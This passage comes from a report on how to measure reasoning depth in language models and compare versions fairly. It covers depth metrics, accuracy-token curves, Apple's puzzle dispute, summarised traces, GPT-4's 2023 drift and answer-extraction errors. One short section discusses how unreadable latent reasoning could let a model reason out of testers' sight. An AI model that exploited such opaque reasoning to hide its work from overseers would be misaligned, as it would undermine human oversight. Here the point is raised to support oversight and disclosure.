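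The researchers tested eight model variants on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 answers to each question. For each variant and benchmark, they sorted the answers into five equal groups by DTR and correlated each group's DTR with its accuracy. The average correlation over the 32 combinations was 0.687, compared with −0.594 when they sorted the answers by token count. Favoring shorter answers would reverse the sign of the second figure, so DTR's advantage over length is only 0.093.

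Each correlation also rests on only five points. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do. Two are negative, including −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the AIME 2024 competition. Grouping hides most of the scatter between individual answers, so even from a correlation of 0.9 we can infer little about any one of them. If the groups mix easy questions with hard ones, the ratio may partly reflect which questions are easy.

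Comparing answers to the same question gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 answers per question and took a majority vote among the half with the highest DTR, which they estimated from the first 50 tokens. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this scored 94.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48 answers and 87.3% for a vote among the shortest half. The gain over the full vote is less than one problem on a thirty-problem competition, but the method used about half as many tokens. DTR seems to carry some information about which of a model's attempts are good.

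DTR is much less suitable for comparing versions. Chen and colleagues ran the same GPT-OSS-120B weights at low, medium and high effort, and DTR fell as effort rose, even though accuracy improved. They suggest that at higher effort the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision, and they warn that DTR might not be comparable across models or modes. A tester who used DTR to measure depth would conclude that the model reasons less deeply at higher effort.

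Dividing by the total number of tokens can change which of two answers scores higher. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-OSS-120B answered a geometry problem correctly in 3,725 tokens with a DTR of 19.0%, and incorrectly in 27,724 tokens with a DTR of 13.9%. The correct answer has the higher ratio, but the incorrect one contains more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens, about 3,850 compared with 710. The choice of divergence also matters. Replacing JSD with the related Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence changed the correlation on AIME 2025 from 0.869 to −0.698.

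Levels differ widely between models as well. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used a stricter definition, under which a token settles only once its top prediction stops changing. The share of tokens settling in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in the base model Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. The other five models had all gone through post-training, but the difference may not mean that post-training makes models process each token more deeply. In one run the base model got stuck in a loop and used only 45 different tokens out of 2,048, and repeated text is probably easy to predict. A fairer comparison would run the base and post-trained versions of a model over the same fixed text. Even then, late settling alone wouldn't identify the tokens that matter for reasoning. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*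 (2026) notes that the criterion picks out too many tokens to be informative by itself.

### Effective depth of layers

Other researchers study how far up the network useful computation continues. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), by Csordás, Manning and Potts, found that in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, the second half of the layers contributes much less to this total than the first half, and skipping the later layers has little effect on the model's output.

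In December 2025, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, asked whether long-reasoning models use more of their layers. They applied five probing methods:

- Residual cosine similarity compares the direction of a layer's output with that of the residual stream. Negative values mean that the layer is erasing features, and positive values mean that it is strengthening them.
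- The logit lens shows where the provisional prediction approaches the final one.
- Layer skipping leaves out a layer for the earlier tokens and measures how much later layers and predictions change.
- Residual erasure replaces one token's internal state with an average one, to find the layer after which that token's information no longer matters.
- Integrated gradients estimate how much each layer contributes to the answer.

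The researchers used each of the first two measures to calculate an effective depth. With cosine similarity, it is the layer where the value changes from negative to positive. With the logit lens, it is the layer where the prediction gets reasonably close to the final one. They compared Qwen2.5 base and instruction-tuned models with versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long traces. On AIME 2024, the effective depth by cosine similarity was layer 30 of 48 for all three 14-billion-parameter models. Across all sizes and methods, the researchers found no significant difference in effective depth between the long-reasoning models and their base models. Effective depth also barely changed between easy sentence-completion questions and competition mathematics.

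Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, repeated the measurement on newer models working through research, coding and data tasks. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-30B were within one layer of each other on every task and measure. Both models processed matched text, so differences in writing style can't have hidden a gap. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) similarly reports, from removing layers one at a time, that the layers that mattered most for mathematics in a base model still mattered most after post-training.

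These results are not evidence against the flattening claim. Long-reasoning models are far better at hard mathematics than their base models, but effective depth doesn't reflect the improvement, so it probably wouldn't reflect a comparable decline either. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to reasoning over longer sequences, which would leave effective depth unchanged. Similarly, if training for brevity or safety made a model stop after five steps instead of fifteen, the computation for each token could stay the same.

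The numbers are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues admit. By one logit-lens measure, the smallest long-reasoning model has an effective depth of 24 layers on AIME 2024 but one layer on GSM8K. The effect of the task also differs between model families. Cui and Luo's cosine measure puts GLM-4.5-Air at layer 13 on research tasks and layer 34 on coding, while Qwen3 stays at 19 or 20 on all three kinds of task.

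Cui and Luo found that skipping a middle layer had little effect in an agent's first turn but a large effect by the fourth. They conclude that models use more layers as the reasoning gets more complex. Length may explain part of this, because one of their measures takes the largest effect at any position in the text, and later turns have more positions. Adding irrelevant text to the early turns would help settle the question.

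Finding a signal in a layer doesn't show that the layer computed it, either. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on internal states to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. The classifiers became informative about 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and about 28% of the way for mathematics. This difference could mean that reasoning needs more layers, but in 12 of 24 cases the classifiers did no better at those depths than a classifier given only the words of the question. Studies that infer depth from layers should include a baseline like this.

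### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on how much serial work a network could do without writing anything down. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

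A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 9. The first hidden layer contributes 2, for a multiplication and a simple threshold function. The second contributes 4 because it must also add four numbers two at a time, which takes two rounds. The output contributes 3. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂(T), where T is the length of the text in tokens, or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. The bound counts elementary arithmetic operations, so it can't be converted into required depth.

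Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest possible circuit, so the researchers measure the one that the architecture provides. Their program uses only the architecture, not the trained weights, so two checkpoints with the same architecture get the same bound for the same length of text, however they were trained. The true minimum could still differ between them because it depends on what the weights compute. Opaque serial depth therefore can't confirm or refute a claim that preference training made a model shallower.

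Opaque serial depth, a bound on unwritten reasoning, becomes useful when a developer changes the architecture. Some proposed designs feed internal vectors back into the network instead of written tokens. If people can't read those vectors, a thousand such passes raise the bound about a thousandfold. A release built this way might write much shorter traces without losing depth, which would badly mislead a tester who relied on them. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a specific version of the measure to support its proposal that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow.

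### Which measures need open weights

The deep-thinking ratio and all five effective-depth probes require open weights, or at least access to what happens inside each layer, so outsiders can't use them on closed products such as Claude or ChatGPT. Calculating opaque serial depth requires details of the architecture, so whether outsiders can do it for a closed model depends on what the developer discloses.

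Deletion and truncation tests can work through text alone, but the tester needs the full trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy. If a product shows only a summary of the reasoning, deleting sentences from the summary doesn't test the reasoning itself. If the product allows it, the tester can turn off hidden reasoning and ask for the steps in the visible answer, which makes the test possible. But the result then applies to a mode that most users of a reasoning model don't rely on for hard problems.

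## Comparing versions at equal effort and output length

Most reasoning models score higher when they write more before answering, at least up to a point. A newer version that writes a third as much as its predecessor can therefore score lower even if it would be more accurate at equal length. To tell whether ability has changed, testers need to measure how each version's accuracy varies with the amount it writes. Running both versions at the same effort setting isn't enough.

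### Why the same setting gives different amounts of reasoning

Effort levels are the usual way to control how much a model reasons. Anthropic describes five, from low, at which Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, to max, at which it always thinks and has no limit on how much. Within a level, the amount of thinking also varies by request, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. A token cap is a cruder control because it counts reasoning and answer together and stops the output at a fixed length, whether or not the model has finished.

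Level names don't carry over reliably between versions, as the earlier example of Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 showed. According to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, older OpenAI reasoning models produced hidden reasoning even when the user set the thinking budget to "none", while on GPT-5.6 the same value turns reasoning off. A tester who compared the two at "none" could mistake the missing reasoning for a loss of ability. Anthropic lets users turn thinking off in Opus 5 at some effort levels, but never in Opus 5.5, so testers can't compare those two models without reasoning.

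Prompt wording can also affect how much a model thinks. Anthropic says that adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages Claude to think on that turn, and that the exact phrasing can change the effect. Testers should give both versions identical prompts, though the same prompt may still trigger more thinking in one than in the other. They should use the effort setting to vary the amount of reasoning, and record how many tokens each version uses.

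### Drawing accuracy-token curves

Testers should run both versions on the same new problems at every effort level, several times per problem. For each version and level, they calculate accuracy and the average number of tokens, including tokens spent on wrong answers. Plotting accuracy against average tokens gives a curve for each version, which is easiest to read with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The default setting is one point on each curve, and testers should report it separately because it is what most users get.

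Suppose version A uses 12,000 tokens per problem at its default effort level and scores 70%. At a lower effort level, it uses 4,000 tokens and scores 60%. Version B uses 4,000 tokens at its default and scores 66%. B scores 4 points lower than A when both run at their defaults, but 6 points higher when both use 4,000 tokens. If A's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of its token count, A needs about 7,700 tokens to reach 66%, nearly twice as many as B.

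These three results don't show whether B has lost ability, because nobody has run it at 12,000 tokens. If B scores 73% there, it is better at both lengths, and users lost accuracy only because the developer chose a lower default. If B levels off at 67%, the curves cross a little above 8,000 tokens and A scores higher beyond that point, which a comparison at 4,000 tokens alone would not show.

Versions given the same number of tokens may not complete the same number of steps. In the earlier example of a number updated ten times, the older version used 40 tokens per update and the newer one used 5. Under a cap of 200 tokens, the older version would stop after five updates and solve none of the problems, although it solves 60% of them when it can finish. A comparison at a short length mostly shows which version writes more compactly. The height at which each curve levels off matters more for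 claims about ability. Testers should draw separate curves for shallow and deep problems, since the curves for deep problems level off later.

The points on a curve should come from changing the setting, not from sorting a version's answers by length. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) found that reasoning models use more tokens and score lower on harder problems, and that an unusually long answer can signal that the model is struggling. Sorting by length would therefore make reasoning look harmful even where it helps. Token use also varied a lot across repeated runs of the same question, even when the model was right every time, so one run per problem gives a poor estimate of the average.

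### Answers that the cap cuts off

A low token cap can cause worse errors than a noisy average. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They ran each model at up to three effort levels. DeepSeek's reasoning model has no effort setting, so they gave it budgets of 2,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens instead.

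| Token budget | Invalid answers | Median error of valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 88.8% | 5.9% |
| 8,000 | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| 16,000 | 0% | 24.2% |

The model used up the smallest budget on reasoning and gave no answer to 355 of the 400 questions. The 45 it did answer were probably easy, so the last column alone would wrongly suggest that the model estimates best when it thinks least. Hobor and colleagues recognise this selection effect and find a milder form in Gemini 3 Pro.

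On an accuracy-token curve, an unfinished answer should count as wrong, because the budget was too small for that problem. Testers who treat it as missing, as the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark does, should compare the versions only on problems that both finished. A simpler method is to raise the cap until hardly any answers hit it and vary the length with the effort setting.

### When more reasoning helps and when it doesn't

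Reasoning helps most clearly on tasks that a network can't do in a single pass. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), one such task was finding the majority in a list. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to random guessing as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every effort level, and its token use rose in proportion to problem size. On simple tasks such as finding the largest number in a list, the models were nearly perfect without reasoning, and longer lists did not make them write more. A fixed token budget therefore limits the size of problem a model can handle, but only on tasks that need written steps.

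Differences in output length between models are much weaker evidence of differences in reasoning depth. Balachandran and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 scored within 3 points of each other on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

Hobor and colleagues report no overall trend in accuracy with effort in their pooled results, but all three OpenAI models improved at each step up in effort. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% throughout. The questions mostly depend on what a model already knows, and a model that doesn't know how common a disease is can't work it out by writing more, so the study is weak evidence about problems with many dependent steps.

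More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant probability statements or Python code to the prompts. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As the researchers raised its reasoning budget, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. Its reasoning traces repeatedly returned to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, became more accurate with more reasoning when the prompts contained irrelevant code.

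The researchers measured the effect of length in two ways. In "controlled overthinking", they requested different reasoning budgets. In "natural overthinking", they set no budget, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but requesting a larger budget did not produce this drop. Ranking answers to the same question removes differences between questions, but an answer may still be long because the model had already made a mistake, so only the controlled version shows the effect of extra reasoning.

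That distinction matters especially for Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles, in which the model works out from interlocking clues who lives where and owns what. These puzzles have a much greater required depth than counting two fruits. When models chose their own reasoning length, longer answers were less accurate for most models, and the researchers conclude that models have trouble staying focused on complex deductions. But when the researchers requested larger budgets, accuracy rose for several models and showed no clear trend for most of the others. The harm from extra reasoning is best established on trivial questions with distracting text, and they found no such harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks. A newer version that thinks longer by default could therefore do worse on trick questions and still have a longer depth horizon.

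### Training models to write less

Developers can shorten traces by adding a length penalty to the reward in reinforcement learning. In its simplest form,

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens).

Suppose the length penalty λ is 0.0001 per token. On an easy problem, 900 tokens of double-checking might raise the success rate from 98% to 99%. This adds 0.01 to the expected reward but incurs a penalty of 0.09, so training removes the double-checking. On a harder problem, 3,000 tokens that raise success from 10% to 60% add 0.5 and incur a penalty of 0.3, so training keeps them. On a very hard problem, 6,000 tokens might raise success from 0% to 30%, but the penalty of 0.6 exceeds the gain of 0.3, so training favours a quick wrong answer. Such a penalty would barely change accuracy on easy problems and would mainly reduce it on problems that need the most reasoning,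 so a benchmark of mostly easy problems would hardly show the loss. A developer could avoid some of this by penalising length only on problems that the model already solves reliably.

Shortening a model's reasoning may reduce its accuracy only slightly on easy problems. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that a model that answers questions about sound reached 77.1% accuracy with a penalty on overthinking and 76.5% without it. However, its best traces were only 35 to 40 tokens long, which is room for just a few steps, so the result can't be extended to problems that need fifteen.

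Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared finished models from mid-2025. On a competition problem about apples on six trees, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. In the traces shown, both models get the right answer. gpt-oss-120b writes in clipped phrases and rechecks its results much less, but it still works through the algebra. It answers the standard Monty Hall puzzle almost immediately and writes a long trace only when the puzzle has been altered, so it at least partly adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem.

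Nous Research also found that successive closed models used fewer tokens, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more. It infers that the closed developers optimised for length. This is plausible, but other changes in training could have contributed. The study could not have detected a loss on the hardest problems, because Nous Research chose questions that models could solve within 30,000 tokens.

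### The dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments

The best-known argument about reasoning and output length began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers must swap sides along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. The Apple researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens, took 25 samples at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

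Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning model V3. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the reasoning versions did better, and on large ones accuracy fell to zero for all of them. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles grew, although most were well below the token limit. Giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

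Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Apple's team had marked models wrong for not solving impossible problems. Lawsen also attributed the Tower of Hanoi failures to output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen, and some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, several models wrote one correctly in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

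The criticism of River Crossing was right, but it didn't explain most of the failures. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible instances and the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. Claude still failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes eleven moves. On Tower of Hanoi, models began to fail at seven or eight disks, though an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the output limit and suggests that models misestimate the available length. That can't explain wrong moves early in an answer, and with ten disks, the first error typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

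Writing a program is also a different task from the original test. A recursive solution to Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines and probably appears many times in training data. Writing one shows that a model can state the method. The original test measured whether it could carry out hundreds of dependent steps without error, so a model can easily pass one and fail the other.

Small errors that add up over many moves explain much of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. If errors are equally likely at every move, that is an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate, R1 would solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles, the latter being less than one success in 25 attempts on average. Its accuracy did fall to about zero at nine disks, which is consistent with the model reasoning the same way at every size.

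Apple's team rejected a related explanation, that models fail because of random token sampling over a long answer. R1 still failed when they set the temperature to zero so that it always produced its most probable token. But the most probable token can be wrong, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its score on a puzzle with a single starting position will be close to either 0% or 100%.

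Later experiments mostly support the idea that errors accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied how many moves the model had to produce. It also labelled the disks in random order to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed, and the decline fitted the paper's model of small random errors adding up. However, Apple found that Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. This fits less well, because a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both.

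Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the model still failed at around eight disks. They conclude that output length wasn't the cause. The result is good evidence against a token limit, but not against accumulating errors, since the model still had to get all 255 moves right. In River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four, and struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is evidently a poor measure of difficulty. Because the study used a newer model, its results don't show that Apple's models would have managed the larger puzzles.

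If small errors on individual moves cause the failures, checking each move should prevent them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes over a million moves. The system asked for one move at a time and sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. If each sample is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, requiring a four-vote lead would result in a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, giving a 99% chance of finishing without a mistake. Because the surrounding program stored the position of the disks between moves, the result doesn't measure how many steps a model can carry out in one trace.

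The decline has persisted in stronger models. Utsho and colleagues tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro and again found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%, which longer reasoning did not reliably prevent. They place the collapse where accuracy falls most steeply, a method that would identify a collapse even in a gradual decline. Their evidence, like Apple's, shows that depth horizons are finite, but not that models stop reasoning at some threshold.

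The habit of abbreviating long answers is the more immediate problem when comparing versions. If a newer version tends to stop partway and write that the pattern continues, it will fail any test that requires the full list of moves, even if its per-step success rate has improved. Testers should read a sample of failed answers and count these early stops separately from wrong moves.

### Token counts and summarised traces

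Providers usually report how many tokens a model has generated, even when they hide some of the text. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company doesn't show its models' reasoning tokens but bills them as output and lists their number in a usage record. Reasoning can make up most of the output even when the reply is short. A sample record in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* lists 148 output tokens for a one-line joke, 128 of which were reasoning.

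Providers' reasoning token counts aren't always reliable. When Nous Research tested models in mid-2025, Anthropic reported the length of the condensed reasoning it displayed, not of the original. Some other providers reported more reasoning tokens than total output tokens, which is impossible. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on the total output tokens billed. It estimated the reasoning tokens by subtracting the visible answer from that total, assuming 3.1 characters per token. If a provider bills 6,000 output tokens and the answer has 3,100 characters, the answer took about 1,000 tokens and the reasoning about 5,000. Testers can use this estimate to check a provider's own count.

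Reading the traces is much more misleading. Nous Research divided the number of characters each service returned by the number of tokens it billed. Open models returned between 3 and 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for complete text. Gemini models returned about one, so Google seems to have condensed their reasoning to a third of its length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 2.8, but later Claude models and OpenAI's returned about 0.3, and their visible text didn't get longer when the reasoning did, so it was evidently a summary.

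A user who moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to one of its successors would have seen about a tenth as much text for the same amount of reasoning. For 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the visible text would have dropped from 28,000 characters to 3,000. This would look like a large loss of depth even if the reasoning had not changed.

A new model may also split text into tokens differently, so the same trace can give a different token count. Testers can check for this by sending the same passage to both versions and comparing the input tokens billed. If the passage uses 20% more tokens in the newer version, they should divide that version's output counts by 1.2 before drawing the curves.

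## Separating changes of format and style from changes in reasoning

Two versions of a model that reason equally well and at equal length can still get different scores, because a marking program may find one version's answers more easily or a judge may prefer one version's style. The first problem occurred several times in the best-known study of a supposed decline, which compared two versions of GPT-4 in 2023.

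### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. In the first version of the paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which many readers took as proof of a decline.

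Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers instead, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed. The March version wrote out steps, but it typically listed the primes to divide by and then said that none was a factor, without doing the divisions.

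Chen and colleagues later added 500 random composite numbers, and accuracy on the new set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always gives the same answer now scores only 50%, but a simple shortcut could still match the March version's score. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, are even or end in 5, so a model that recognised only those and called every other number prime would score about 84%. In one of the paper's examples, the March version wrongly wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

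The behaviour did change, though. The June version's answers about primes averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March, even though the prompt asked for steps. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. A second task shows the drawback more clearly. The model had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1 + 0 = 1.

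| Task and prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, steps not requested | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Primes, steps requested | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, steps not requested | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, steps requested | 83.6% | 35.2% |

When not asked for steps, the June version did slightly better on happy numbers than the March version, so the missing steps could account for the whole drop. Users who relied on step-by-step prompts lost a lot of accuracy, so their complaints were justified. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this doesn't show a loss of ability, but it doesn't show that the ability was intact either, because neither group reported a prompt that got the June version to write its steps.

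GPT-4's apparent decline in coding came from a change in formatting. Chen and colleagues submitted its solutions to 50 easy programming problems to an online judge, which accepted 52% of them in March and 10% in June. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in the marks that chat windows use to format code, so the judge could not run it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, while the March version still solved 52%.

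Formatting can also create a false gain. In a test where GPT-4 looked up facts in Wikipedia through a harness, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In March the harness often could not parse the model's output, and in at least one such case the model had found the right answer.

### How answer extraction changes a score

Answer extraction is the step in which a program finds the final answer in a model's output for marking. Suppose an old version solves 70% of the problems in a test and the program misses 1% of its right answers. Its score is 0.70 × 0.99, or about 69%. A new version solves 72%, but it now writes its answers in full sentences, and the program misses 12% of the right ones. Its score is 0.72 × 0.88, or about 63%. The measured score falls by 6 points even though the share of problems solved rises by 2 points.

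Real extraction programs can miss far more than that. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, rescored answers that Llama 3 8B had written for *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The task was to join the last letters of four names. On the same recorded outputs, the model scored 35% when a strict text pattern extracted the answers, 57% when a second language model did, and 61% when a looser set of patterns did. The strict pattern rejected answers such as "The answer is AAA R." because of the space. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after reading this model's rejected answers, so they might not work as well on another version. Testers should write their patterns from samples of both versions' outputs and then leave them unchanged for the main test.

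Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured these losses for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, and marked the outputs using text patterns and standard matching rules. They compared the results with labels from a larger model, which agreed with people 97.5% of the time. This marking method could fail to find an answer, or find a correct answer but not recognise it as correct.

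| Model and task | Points lost, answer not found | Points lost, answer not recognised | Change in rank among 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.8 | 4.6 | up 4.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 2.7 | up 3.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | down 17.6 |

The program understated Llama 3 70B's lead over Llama 3 8B in mathematics by 25 points. The two models differ in size and aren't successive releases, but a change in post-training could alter a model's answer format just as much. Larger models usually made fewer formatting errors, but here the larger model lost more points, so testers can't assume that the weaker model's score is the more understated one.

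An unreadable answer lowers a model's score only if it would otherwise have been marked correct. Llama 3 70B broke the format in over 60% of its mathematics answers but lost only 29 points, because many of those answers were wrong anyway. Measuring the loss therefore requires checking whether the unreadable answers are correct.

It can also be unclear which answer to extract. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 often answered "No" to the prime-number question, worked through the steps and then concluded that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues scored the first answer. Scoring the last answer would have raised the March version's score and made the improvement in June smaller, when GPT-3.5 had started to reason before answering.

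### Finding and correcting extraction errors

The easiest check is to mark the same outputs using several methods of extracting the answer. If the version that scores higher depends on the method, the test can't show which one reasons better. One of the methods should recognise an answer by its meaning. On competition mathematics, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the text patterns they tested agreed with their labels 73% of the time, while a small model they trained for marking agreed 94% of the time.

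Someone should also mark a random sample of each version's outputs by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports an audit of 500 responses in which the program extracted an answer from 98.7%. The failures included responses with several contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endlessly repeated characters. Each version needs its own audit because an average can hide differences between versions.

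Testers can then use the sample to correct the automatic score. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) does this with a method called prediction-powered inference. Its answer extractor, a language model, was right 95% to 99% of the time depending on the task. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected score = automatic score on all outputs + average of (hand mark − automatic mark) on the sample,

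where each mark is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In the example above, the new version's automatic score was 63.4%. If a hand check of 300 outputs found 26 right answers that the program had rejected, and no wrong ones that it had accepted, the correction would be 8.7 points and the corrected score 72.1%. The old version would need a correction of less than a point.

Papers differ on how to score outputs that remain unreadable. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes them from accuracy, although it describes them as genuine failures of the model. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, because following the requested format is partly a language skill. Its improved extraction rules for Korean still failed on up to 15% of some models' answers, which is enough to reverse a comparison between two versions with close scores. It is better to report the shares of right,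 wrong and unreadable answers for each version, so that readers can see whether a score fell because of more wrong answers or more unreadable ones.

### Prompts that suit one version better

A prompt's format can favour one version of a model over another. Chat models are trained with a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that these models score lower without the template, while some base models may score higher without it. Testing a base model and its post-trained version with the same template will therefore probably put one of them at a disadvantage.

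Evaluation software adds its own prompts and rules for extracting answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two popular packages with the same hardware and settings. The first model scored 26.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with both packages, but the second scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with the other. That gap is four answers out of 90, so some of it could be chance, but many papers report improvements of about that size.

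Poor prompts and answer extraction can make a training method look much better than it is. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of the papers reported a score for the original model, before this training, that was well below the one reported by its developer or an independent evaluation. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model had when the original was evaluated properly. They blame unsuitable formats, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling settings and output limits that differed between the two models.

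One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little to do with the right answer. It reported gains on 500 mathematics problems of 16.4 points from rewarding format alone and 21.4 points from random rewards. It measured the untrained model at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues, using a better evaluation, measured it at 64.3% on the same problems. The format reward brought the model to about 65%, roughly the same as that untrained score. Random rewards brought it to about 70%, so under-measurement may not explain that whole gain.

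A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too, but Chandak and colleagues couldn't check this because, as far as they knew, the trained weights had not been released. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated this model in the same way before and after training, and found that three reinforcement learning methods raised its score from 64.3% to between 76% and 80%. That is a real gain, but only about half the 28.8 points that *Spurious Rewards* reported from training with correct answers.

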